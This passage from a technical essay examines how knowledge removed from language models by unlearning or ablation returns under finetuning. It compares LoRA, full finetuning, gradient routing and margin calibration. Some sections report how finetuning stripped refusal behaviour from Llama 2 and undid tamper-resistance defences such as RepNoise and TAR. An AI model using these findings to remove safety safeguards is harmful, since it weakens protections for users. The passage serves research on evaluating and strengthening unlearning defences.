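If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, in models of several sizes and families. On average, it made up for only part of the loss, and the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

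Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the recovery after an attention head is removed to rescaling, rather than to backup by other components. Before a model computes its token scores, it divides its final activations by a number proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes that number smaller, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it leaves everything else 2 per cent larger. The score changes by $0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21$, a smaller drop than the 0.5 we expected, though no other component has changed its output.

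Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a single explanation for self-repair in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, though others have doubted that there is one. In their account, the components that compensate for an ablated component already oppose it in the intact model. Removing it releases that opposition, so the compensation is not a reaction to damage.

They asked four models whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They changed those neurons' activations in steps, measured by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ a neuron has its normal value, at 0 its value says nothing about the verdict, and at −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite verdict. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict followed

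$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

A component with an own contribution of 0.5 and $\gamma=-1$ contributes −0.5 in the intact model, working against the correct verdict, and +0.5 once the main neuron's signal is gone. An experimenter who compared only those two points would conclude that a backup had switched on, but the component's contribution changed with the signal at the same slope throughout. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise.

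Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses between them fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out a gentle curve. They tested only one task in these models and chose components whose weights pointed to words about truth and falsehood. They found the same pattern in seven attention heads of GPT-2 small on a second task. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier 30 per cent, because replacing a neuron's value with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the model's activations the way removing a head does.

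On either account, self-repair cannot explain a gain made during finetuning, because it is complete before the first training step and already included in the score after ablation. Bayazit and colleagues' mask search also evaluated the ablated GPT-2 on its final output, so self-repair had already not preserved the target facts.

Self-repair might still leave a weak signal for finetuning to amplify. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of self-repair comes from components that have stopped suppressing the answer. These components don't have to contain a copy of the fact, so self-repair alone is poor evidence that a spare copy exists.

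### Freezing the critical weights

Another test for rerouting is to freeze the weights behind a behaviour and see whether finetuning changes the behaviour anyway. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this with refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat normally refuses harmful requests, but finetuning on a few harmless instructions can make it refuse less often. They ranked the model's weights by importance to refusal, froze the most important ones and finetuned the rest. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

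| Weights frozen | 10 finetuning examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped when finetuning used ten examples. With 100 examples, it made almost no difference until two thirds of the weights were frozen, and little even then. Yet removing less than 3 per cent of the same model's weights destroyed refusal almost completely and left much of the model's general ability. Refusal therefore depended on a small set of weights, but freezing them did not preserve it when finetuning used 100 examples.

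Wei and colleagues suggest that finetuning creates new pathways that bypass the old ones. Regrowth can't explain the result, since the frozen weights could not move, but the experiment differs from a test of unlearning in two important ways. The frozen weights kept their original values, whereas an ablation would have set them to zero, and finetuning had to override a habit, which may be much easier than rebuilding a fact. A small change elsewhere that makes the model more likely to begin with "Sure" could be enough to stop a refusal, but a general change like that won't supply a date or a name. Freezing two thirds of the weights also left more than two billion free to change, far more than a typical LoRA correction trains.

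### Deleting a region chosen in advance

After ordinary training, an experimenter can never be sure of having found every weight that stores a fact. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose where the knowledge will go before the model learns it, so they don't have to search for it afterward. During training, they block or reduce the gradients from chosen data everywhere except in one region of the network. The model uses all its weights to make predictions, but it stores most of what it learns from those data in that region, which they can later delete.

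They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The stories to forget were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to the network and trained it from scratch, routing chosen words in the forest stories to those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly finetuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. To test for relearning, they trained this model on 64 forest stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on new forest stories.

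The extra neurons had been deleted, so they could not regrow. The comparison also included a retrained control, which was trained only on the other stories. When every forest story was labelled, the control resisted relearning best. RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining undid most of it. After correcting for damage to general ability, Cloud and colleagues found that their method resisted relearning about as well as RMU, and that combining the two worked better than using either alone. Some of the deleted ability still came back faster than the control learned it, presumably through knowledge stored outside the extra neurons.

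The method compared more favorably with filtering when some forest stories were unlabeled. A filtered model learns from every story the filter misses. In a routed model, training on such stories tends to use features that already exist in the chosen region, so the rest of the model learns less from them. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*.

They also routed 20 words about viruses and genes to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After they finetuned the model on web text and then on two of the biology documents, the increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text. Most of the initial increase had therefore been general damage, and the remaining difference of 0.15 is the part specific to biology.

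In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the technique and gave the clearest comparison of relearning speeds. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and assigned biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. Biology articles could change only those weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the biology weights off, so the model had to predict without them. After training, they set all the biology weights to zero.

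They then finetuned all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles and counted the steps until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything.

| Model | Steps to regain ordinary biology loss |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 |
| Trained without biology or related subjects | 350 |
| Biology region set to zero | 350 |

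The models were finetuned directly on biology, so all of them were bound to learn it eventually. The filtered models, which had never been given biology articles, provide a baseline for how long that takes. The model with the zeroed region took just as long, so by this measure it had kept nothing that helped it relearn faster. If the zeros cover both the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron, as the description of the split suggests, the zeroed region cannot regrow, by the gradient argument above. The same argument applies to an attention head whose weights are all zero.

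This counts against the idea that networks have a general ability to restore lost knowledge using other parts of the network. Other neurons did take over, but only as fast as if the model were learning the subject for the first time. The RMU model's sevenfold advantage came from what RMU had left in place. Fast recovery after an ordinary ablation probably has a similar cause. Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned models relearn quickly because it is hard to identify the right part of a network after training, which would leave a lot for finetuning to amplify.

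Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks out of the chosen region. They trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the Spanish region, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, equal to 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. The share was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

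Another possible explanation is that the zeroed model was worse overall and therefore slower to learn anything. Its loss on general text was slightly higher, so Shilov and colleagues compared it with models trained on filtered data and stopped early, at the same general loss. In the later stages of finetuning, its progress matched that of the model trained without biology articles. The models are very small by current standards, and loss on Wikipedia text is a coarser measure than answers to questions about particular facts.

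Both methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) move knowledge after pretraining, in models with many *experts*, interchangeable feed-forward blocks of which only a few process each token. They copy the experts used much more often for hazardous texts than for general texts. They then continue training so that hazardous texts update no experts except the copies, and finally remove the copies. Some of the knowledge remains in the original experts and in the attention layers, which this training does not change, so they finish with a light application of RMU.

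In their headline result, finetuning on 250 million tokens raised the accuracy of their version of Qwen3.5 on hazardous biology questions from 32.4 to only 42.8 per cent, while a version unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent. But by their description, they put the removed experts back before finetuning and took them out again afterwards, which also removed whatever those experts had learned or relearned in between. This procedure is sensible for a developer who wants to keep training before release. It does not show what would happen if someone finetuned the published model, which has no such experts to absorb the knowledge.

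### Holding the removed weights at zero

The control that separates regrowth from rerouting is to finetune with the ablated weights held at zero. Under full finetuning, the experimenter resets them after every step. LoRA needs more care, because its correction can fill the gap, so the mask has to cover the correction as well. If $m$ has a 1 for each removed weight, the matrix in use should be

$$W'=(1-m)\odot\Big(W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big).$$

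If the lost facts return only when the removed weights are free to change, regrowth is responsible. If they return while those weights are held at zero, the network must be using another route. Comparing it with a retrained control that has the same weights held at zero can show which route. If the control learns the facts just as fast, that suggests takeover by the remaining weights. If the unlearned model recovers more than the control, something outside the removed part survived. The test is clearest when the finetuning data leave out the facts being tested, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

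| Mechanism | Do the removed weights have to change? | Must the finetuning data teach the lost fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Regrowth | Yes | Not always |
| Amplification | No | Not always |
| Takeover | No | Yes |
| Self-repair | No | No finetuning takes place |

Among the studies here, Cloud and colleagues met the condition in their story model by deleting the neurons, and Shilov and colleagues probably met it through the vanishing gradient. Both studies used models trained to keep the knowledge in one place, so neither shows how much knowledge survives outside a mask found after ordinary training. Wei and colleagues froze critical weights, but at their original values. Lo and colleagues do not report holding the pruned weights at zero, and Bayazit and colleagues left them free to change under full finetuning.

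Holding the removed weights at zero also changes how finetuning affects the other weights. In the toy model, the spare path rose to 0.99 when the main weight was held at zero, but only to 0.30 when it could move. The control therefore shows how much rerouting can recover, which may be more than it contributed in the ordinary run. To measure that contribution, the experimenter can finetune normally, set the original weights back to zero and repeat the test. In the toy model this leaves a score of 0.30, too low to count as an answer, so the recovery depended on the main weight growing back, even though the spare path was available.

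## Does the number of trainable parameters explain the differences?

In GPT-2 small, head tuning trains 769 parameters, rank-16 LoRA about 590,000 and full finetuning 124 million. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, LoRA recovered lost knowledge faster than full finetuning. This is evidence against the explanation that methods which train more parameters recover more because they have more room to restore the knowledge, though the learning rates may have caused the difference.

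If the number of trainable parameters explains the differences, recovery should rise with that number, and two methods that train the same number of parameters should recover the same amount, whichever layers they train. Recovery here means the unlearned model's gain from training minus the retrained control's. Without the second condition, the rise could be due to something else that varies with the count, such as access to the damaged layer.

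The number of trainable parameters needed to restore unlearned facts should depend on what unlearning did. In the earlier toy model, two facts depended on one shared weight $g$, so training $g$ alone restores both. It would also restore a thousand facts if they all depended on $g$, and training more parameters would not help. But if an ablation zeroed a separate weight for each of a thousand facts, restoring them all would take about a thousand trainable parameters and finetuning data that state every fact.

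If the knowledge is latent, recovery should rise steeply at small $P$ and then level off, provided that some of the trainable parameters are in a useful place. If the knowledge is gone, accuracy should grow with capacity and with the amount of data that states the facts. It should grow just as much in the retrained control, so $R$ should be zero at every $P$.

### How few parameters can be enough

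*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures this curve for capabilities that pretrained models have but don't readily show. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at the top, fitted the results across several tasks, model sizes and model families.

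As a rough illustration, we can draw such a curve through 50 per cent at 100 parameters and 95 per cent at 10,000:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{1}{1+(100/P)^{0.64}}.$$

With 590,000 trainable parameters, LoRA recovers 99.6 per cent, so full finetuning could add less than half a percentage point. With 769 parameters, the share recovered is about 79 per cent. Yet the head that Bayazit and colleagues trained on their ablated GPT-2 scored near chance. If the lost facts were latent and only the number of trainable parameters mattered, that head should have done much better.

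The curve is only approximate, because its lower point is a best case and the models it is based on had not undergone unlearning, which may hide knowledge more thoroughly than pretraining does. Perhaps most importantly, randomly chosen parameters can change the model's features, unlike a scoring head.

We can also count bits of information instead of parameters. Donoway, Joren and colleagues do this because a model that is taught a capability and a model that already had it can start from the same score and finish at the same score. In Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the measure is

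$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

The sum adds up the model's loss on each training example just before it first trains on that example. The other term is the loss the finished model $\theta^*$ would have on $n$ new examples. The difference estimates how much the model learned that also helps with new examples.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 four-option questions. It starts by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and ends with a loss of 0.1 bits on new questions. If its loss drops to 0.1 after the first five questions, the losses add up to 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.1 = 19.5 bits, and the EDL is 19.5 − 100 × 0.1 = 9.5 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over the whole set, it averages 1.05 bits per question, and the EDL is 105 − 10 = 95 bits. Both models end with the same loss, but the second needed ten times as much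 information. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that, in real models, elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

The birthdays of invented people are effectively random labels to a model that never learned them. Donoway and colleagues show that random labels give an EDL near zero, because memorising some of them does not help to predict others. Suppose we finetune on some forgotten birthdays and test on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did. The retrained control should have an EDL near zero and gain almost nothing on the test. If the unlearned model has a small positive EDL and a large gain, it still held knowledge that was easy to unlock. Both terms can be computed from an ordinary training log and a test set, so this would be easy to add to an unlearning experiment.

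### What an adapter could store

Suppose the facts really are gone and finetuning has to write them in again. If the model can already tell the questions apart, only the answers need storing. With $N$ facts and $V$ equally likely answers to each, that takes

$$N\log_2 V\ \text{bits}.$$

For 1,000 facts whose answers are single tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, this comes to 1,000 × log₂ 50,257, or about 15,600 bits. Real answers are more predictable than random tokens, so the true figure is lower. Picking the right one of five options for each fact takes only about 2,300 bits in total.

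*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, bases its estimate of network capacity on earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that networks can store 2 bits per parameter after very long training on synthetic data. An adapter will surely store less in a short run, so the table also includes a pessimistic guess of 0.1 bits per parameter. The LoRA rows assume corrections to GPT-2 small's joint attention matrices, which require 36,864 parameters per unit of rank.

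| Method | Trainable parameters | Facts stored at 2 bits each | Facts stored at 0.1 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 769 | 100 | 5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 36,864 | 4,700 | 240 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 589,824 | 76,000 | 3,800 |
| Full finetuning | 124,439,808 | 16 million | 800,000 |

("Each" refers to the parameters. Every fact costs 15.6 bits.)

Even on the pessimistic assumption, rank-16 LoRA has nearly four times the capacity needed to store a thousand facts. Most of the forget sets discussed so far contain no more facts than that, so if LoRA recovers less than full finetuning on one of them, limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason. Capacity could limit recovery with the small scoring head, though the frozen features are probably a bigger obstacle.

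The finetuning data also limit what an adapter can learn, however many parameters it has. Yoon and colleagues' model lost ten full names, which amount to about 750 bits at five tokens each from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. The same-wording finetuning set contained none of these names, so it supplied almost none of that information, and a larger adapter could not have made up for the gap. When the finetuning data leave out the tested facts, extra trainable parameters can help only by reaching or repairing what remains in the model after unlearning.

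### When LoRA falls behind

The capacity limit does appear when there is enough to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared full finetuning with LoRA on all the large matrices in each layer, training Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. The training data was either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions with answers, which the model went through several times. The model is old now, but few studies have varied the rank so widely on such hard material. The scores are percentages of programming or school mathematics problems solved, and the parameter counts follow from the shapes of the model's matrices.

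| Method | Trainable parameters | Code, raw text | Maths, raw text | Code, questions | Maths, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 16.2 | 15.8 | 35.8 | 58.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 160 million | 19.6 | 16.3 | 41.7 | 62.4 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 640 million | 22.4 | 20.2 | 49.8 | 62.5 |
| Full finetuning | 6.7 billion | 26.3 | 29.3 | 47.0 | 64.2 |

The raw-text columns show results after 20 billion tokens, and the question columns show results after four passes. Full finetuning reached 49.7 on the code questions after eight passes, level with rank 256.

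LoRA's weaker performance on raw text seems to fit the parameter-count hypothesis. We can use the same bit count as before to check whether storage is the reason. Thinking Machines put the loss on typical language-model data at about one bit per token, so memorising 20 billion tokens would take about 20 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, rank-256 LoRA can hold only about 1.3 billion bits, so it would be expected to fall behind.

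Something other than storage must account for most of the gap on the code questions, where rank 64 scored 8 points below rank 256. The questions contain 73 million tokens, or about 73 million bits at one bit per token, and rank 64 can hold 320 million bits. One bit per token is enough to memorise the text word for word, which is more than a model needs to learn from it.

Training settings could explain some of the differences. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks did well only when the scale $\alpha$ grew with the rank, and that LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than full finetuning. On the question datasets, LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full finetuning. For raw code, however, they report the same rate for both, so part of LoRA's deficit there may come from training too slowly. Slow training can't fully explain LoRA's deficits, because on raw mathematics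 its rate was four times that of full finetuning and its deficit was even larger.

Thinking Machines repeated the comparison on newer Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized instruction datasets, LoRA on all layers learned as fast as full finetuning and reached the same loss. Lower ranks followed the same loss curve at first but then fell behind, as if the adapter had run out of capacity, and this happened later at higher ranks. *Bits That Count* likewise reports that capacity limits measured in bits predict when LoRA will do worse than full finetuning.

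In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, low-rank adaptation matched full finetuning even at rank 1. A run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most about one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Unlearning experiments are much closer to this case than to training on 20 billion tokens of code.

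Even on small datasets, large batches still hurt LoRA's performance more than full finetuning's, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines attributes this to LoRA training a product of two matrices, which behaves differently from training the weight matrix directly. A researcher using large batches could therefore see LoRA recover less unlearned knowledge and wrongly conclude that it has too few parameters.

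Their result on learning rates also bears on the earlier comparison of LoRA and full finetuning. Across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full finetuning. For runs of under about 100 steps, they suggest a ratio of 15, based on preliminary evidence. Yoon and colleagues used a ratio of 50 in runs of at most 47 steps. If Yoon and colleagues' LoRA rate was about right, their full finetuning rate should have been more than three times as high.

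### Where the parameters sit

Models with similar numbers of trainable parameters can learn unequally well. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on the attention matrices alone at rank 256 (250 million parameters) and on the feed-forward matrices alone at rank 128 (240 million). The feed-forward version learned clearly better. Applying LoRA to both sets of matrices brought no further improvement, although it trained many more parameters. This contradicts the hypothesis that parameter count explains the differences in ordinary learning, and there is no obvious reason why recovery should be different.

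The word "head" can mislead here too. In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on Wikipedia passages and other texts, then tested how well an attacker could use the model's loss to distinguish those texts from unseen ones. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training passage as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, the AUC was 0.9999 after full finetuning, 0.89 after head tuning and 0.79 after LoRA.

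Head tuning memorised more than LoRA, which departs from the usual order of the methods but matches their order by number of trainable parameters. These models generated text, so the head was presumably the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B that layer has 131 million weights, while rank-16 LoRA on the query and key matrices, as Hou and colleagues used it, trains 8.4 million.

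This is still weak support, because Hou and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for all methods, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage. The placement of LoRA's corrections mattered as well. In a separate comparison on the Wikipedia text, the AUC was 0.55 with corrections in the attention layer, 0.58 in what they call the projection layer and 0.62 in both. Using both layers also trains more parameters, so that result can't separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of placement.

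The LoRA model also memorised less of the training passages than the head-tuned model but learned the task better, predicting unseen Wikipedia text with a perplexity of 8.3 against 9.0 (lower is better). If the finetuning data in an unlearning test contain the lost facts, a method that memorises strongly may therefore seem best at recovering those facts when it is only best at learning them again from the data.

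### The same score from a different update

LoRA and full finetuning can also reach the same score by changing the weights in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such differences with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads its input along the direction $v_i$ and writes along the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The directions are called singular vectors. After finetuning, most of the strong singular vectors closely match ones from before. A new vector $y$ is an *intruder dimension* if it resembles none of the old ones, so that

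$$\max_i \cos(y,u_i)<\varepsilon$$

for some chosen threshold $\varepsilon$.

A vector can be unlike all the old directions even though they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector spread evenly over the old directions has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them. If the old matrix has no strength above 10 and finetuning adds a piece of strength 20 along such a vector, the strongest direction in the new matrix will be an intruder.

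Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in Llama 2 7B after LoRA at ranks up to 256, and almost none among the ten strongest directions after full finetuning. A rank-2,048 LoRA version trained on mathematics had none. But $\alpha$ and the learning rate also mattered. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank, and higher learning rates produced more of them without changing the number of parameters.

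Intruder dimensions harmed performance outside the finetuning task. When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate for RoBERTa, a smaller language model, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how much worse the model became at predicting its original training text. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, they cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength, which undid a third of this damage and lowered the task score by only 0.1 per cent. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength made the damage worse.

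None of these models had undergone unlearning, and the damage was to abilities that finetuning was not meant to affect. But the method would suit unlearned models well. After LoRA restores some lost facts, an experimenter could weaken the intruders and test again. If the facts disappear, LoRA had restored them through new directions; if they stay, it had probably repaired old ones. The experimenter should compare the singular vectors of the LoRA-tuned model with those of the original model as well as the ablated one, because otherwise a direction that the ablation removed and LoRA restored would look like an intruder.

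Full finetuning makes high-rank changes, but this does not show that the task needed high rank, or that low rank explains LoRA's differences. In one Llama 2 matrix, Biderman and colleagues needed more than 1,500 of 4,096 directions to capture 90 per cent of the change that training on code had made. However, adding a little random noise to a matrix also gives a change that is similarly spread across directions.

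### Taking the explanations apart

An experimenter could isolate the effect of parameter count by training randomly chosen sets of weights, spread evenly over the same matrices and ranging in size from ten weights to all of them. They would need to retune the learning rate for each size. Running this on both an unlearned model and a retrained control would measure $R(P)$ directly and show whether it levels off early.

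The location of the trainable parameters can vary while their number stays the same. In GPT-2 small, rank-16 corrections to the joint attention matrices take 294,912 parameters whether they are applied to the lower six layers or the upper six. Bayazit and colleagues removed weights only from the upper half, so corrections to the lower layers would act before the layers with removed weights, and corrections to the upper layers would act within them. The removed weights should stay at zero in both versions.

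A more extreme test would compare LoRA with a head that has far more trainable parameters. GPT-2's next-token layer has 38.6 million weights, 65 times as many as rank-16 LoRA. GPT-2 also uses these weights as its input embeddings, so the experimenter would train only a separate copy for the output, which keeps the features frozen. This head should recover more of the unlearned knowledge than LoRA if parameter count decides the outcome, and much less if access to the damaged layers does.

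The effect of rank is harder to separate from that of parameter count, because in LoRA the rank also sets the count. One way to separate them is to compare updates that train the same number of parameters but can reach different ranks. A rank-1 update to a 768 × 768 matrix trains 1,536 parameters. An update restricted to the diagonal and one adjacent band, which wraps round at the corner, also trains 1,536, but its rank can be as high as 768. If both updates recover the same facts at their best learning rates, low rank was not what limited recovery. Different results would be harder to interpret, because the band also restricts which features can interact.

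The *learning rate* needs a separate search for each method, as described earlier. The search should select the rate that recovers the most unlearned knowledge, which may not be the rate that best learns the finetuning data.

That leaves how well a method *learns the task at all*. A small head may score badly on multiple-choice questions even when the model has lost nothing. The remedy, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments, is to finetune the original model in the same way and use it as a ceiling. Take some invented scores on a five-option test, where guessing gives 20 per cent:

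| Method | Original model | Unlearned model | Share of above-chance score regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 30 | 28 | 8/10 = 80% |
| Full finetuning | 50 | 44 | 24/30 = 80% |

The unlearned model scores 16 points higher after full finetuning than after head tuning, but both methods recover the same share of what they achieve on an undamaged model. The difference in raw scores here comes entirely from how well each method learns to answer the questions. However, the recovered share is very uncertain when scores are as close to chance as 28 and 30 per cent. On 500 questions, each of those scores has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the difference between them.

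## Does a removal that resists one finetuning method resist the others?

Some unlearning methods aim to make a model resist later finetuning. Developers often test such a defence with only one kind of finetuning, but it may not work against other kinds, because they may change the model in ways the defence does not block.

Suppose a forgotten answer has the score $gx+y$. Before unlearning, $g=x=1$ and $y=0$, so the score is 1. Unlearning then sets $x$ to 0. Finetuning $x$ alone would restore the answer, because the gradient on $x$ is the error times $g$. A developer guarding only against this can also set $g$ to 0, which makes the gradient on $x$ zero, so training $x$ never restores the answer. But a method that can also change $y$ raises the score to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 in three steps if each step halves the error. If $x$ belongs to an attention matrix and $y$ to a feed-forward matrix, LoRA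 restores the answer when applied to both kinds of matrix but not when applied to the attention matrices alone.

Full finetuning can change the weights more freely than LoRA, but it does not always recover more. LoRA can revive the fully zeroed GPT-2 neuron described earlier, while full finetuning leaves it dead.

In principle, if no full finetuning run could restore the removed knowledge, no LoRA run could either, because full finetuning can reach every model that LoRA can. But an experiment tests only a few training runs, and another learning rate, dataset or number of steps may lead to weights far from any that those runs reached.

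### Defences that failed a different test

RepNoise was an early example of a defence whose resistance depended on the finetuning settings. It failed once Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of them. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two defences whose developers had reported strong resistance. They found that small changes to the finetuning setup could undermine both results, and in some cases even a different random seed changed the outcome.

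TAR simulates an attacker's finetuning during training and adjusts the model so that the simulated attack achieves little. In Che and colleagues' tests, it resisted finetuning better than the other methods but left the model barely fluent. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that such a result is ambiguous, because TAR checks the model's other abilities only before the simulated finetuning. A model that hardly learns from any finetuning could pass that check and also show little recovery.

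Other defences add noise, smoothing or simulated attacks to NPO. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these variants with plain NPO on a small Llama 3 model. They finetuned each model with rank-8 LoRA on 20 of the 400 forgotten TOFU questions and tested it on others from the same set. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. Plain NPO scored 0.35 and the seven variants averaged 0.41, so the added protection did not help in this test. The average is slightly unfair to the variants, because some of them had forgotten less before finetuning. CRNPO, which had the worst score at 0.58, had hardly unlearned the answers at all.

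Li and colleagues also tested one such variant, which uses sharpness-aware minimisation to make unlearning stable under small changes to the weights. On a different Llama model and a smaller forget set, this variant too recovered slightly more than plain NPO.

### Pushing the answers further down

Yin and colleagues trace the weakness to the point at which unlearning stops. They measure the *margin* of the correct token, which compares its probability with that of the most likely wrong token:

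$$m=\log p(\text{correct})-\log \max_{v\neq\text{correct}}p(v).$$

The margin between the correct token and its strongest rival is measured at the position in each answer where the model is least certain, then averaged over the forget set. In a model retrained without the forget set, the average was −4.0, which makes the correct token about 55 times less likely than its strongest rival. In 14 unlearned models of the same size, the average lay between −2.3 and −0.1, so the correct token was at most about ten times less likely. Across three model sizes, 41 of 42 unlearned models had a higher average than the retrained model of the same size, and the exception had lost most of its general ability.

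NPO stops early because its push on a token fades as the token's probability falls, while training on the retain set keeps pulling in the other direction. *Margin calibration* continues from a finished unlearned model and adds a push that depends on the margin instead:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\!\big(1+e^{\kappa(m-m_{\text{ref}})}\big),\qquad \kappa=5.$$

The slope of this loss is 0.99 when a token's margin is one unit above the reference, 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.007 when the margin is one unit below. The push therefore stays at nearly full strength until the margin gets close to the reference, however unlikely the token has become. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the reference's.

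The calibration was a LoRA correction of rank 32. Yin and colleagues then tried to recover the answers with LoRA at ranks 8 and 32, with full finetuning and with *soft prompts*. Soft prompts leave the model's weights unchanged and train artificial input vectors, here 100, that precede the question. The table shows ROUGE-L on forgotten questions that were not in the finetuning data, without and with calibration.

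| Unlearning method | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 32 | Soft prompts | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.429 → 0.158 | 0.399 → 0.235 | 0.031 → 0.026 | 0.408 → 0.088 |
| NPO | 0.348 → 0.246 | 0.325 → 0.248 | 0.039 → 0.026 | 0.342 → 0.246 |
| SimNPO | 0.458 → 0.025 | 0.438 → 0.272 | 0.441 → 0.039 | 0.450 → 0.026 |
| UNDIAL | 0.381 → 0.282 | 0.306 → 0.276 | 0.314 → 0.250 | 0.390 → 0.284 |
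| CRNPO | 0.579 → 0.206 | 0.560 → 0.252 | 0.473 → 0.018 | 0.572 → 0.181 |

(SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not refer back to the original model. UNDIAL trains the model toward its own earlier predictions with the correct token's score reduced.)

Calibration lowered the score in every cell, but the amount of protection varied with the finetuning method. After SimNPO and calibration, rank-8 LoRA and full finetuning both left the score near 0.025, but rank-32 LoRA raised it to 0.272. Testing only the first two would have made this model look almost immune.

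Without any calibration, the models unlearned by gradient ascent and NPO scored below 0.04 under soft prompts but 0.43 and 0.35 under LoRA. A developer who tested only soft prompts would have concluded that these models needed no further defence.

It isn't clear why rank 32 should matter so much for SimNPO. The calibration also had rank 32, so a rank-32 correction to the same matrices could cancel it exactly, while a rank-8 correction usually couldn't. But this doesn't explain why full finetuning, which could also cancel the calibration, did not do so in this experiment. The result may also be unstable, since the SimNPO model's score under rank-8 LoRA ranged from 0.015 to 0.239 when Yin and colleagues varied the calibration settings.

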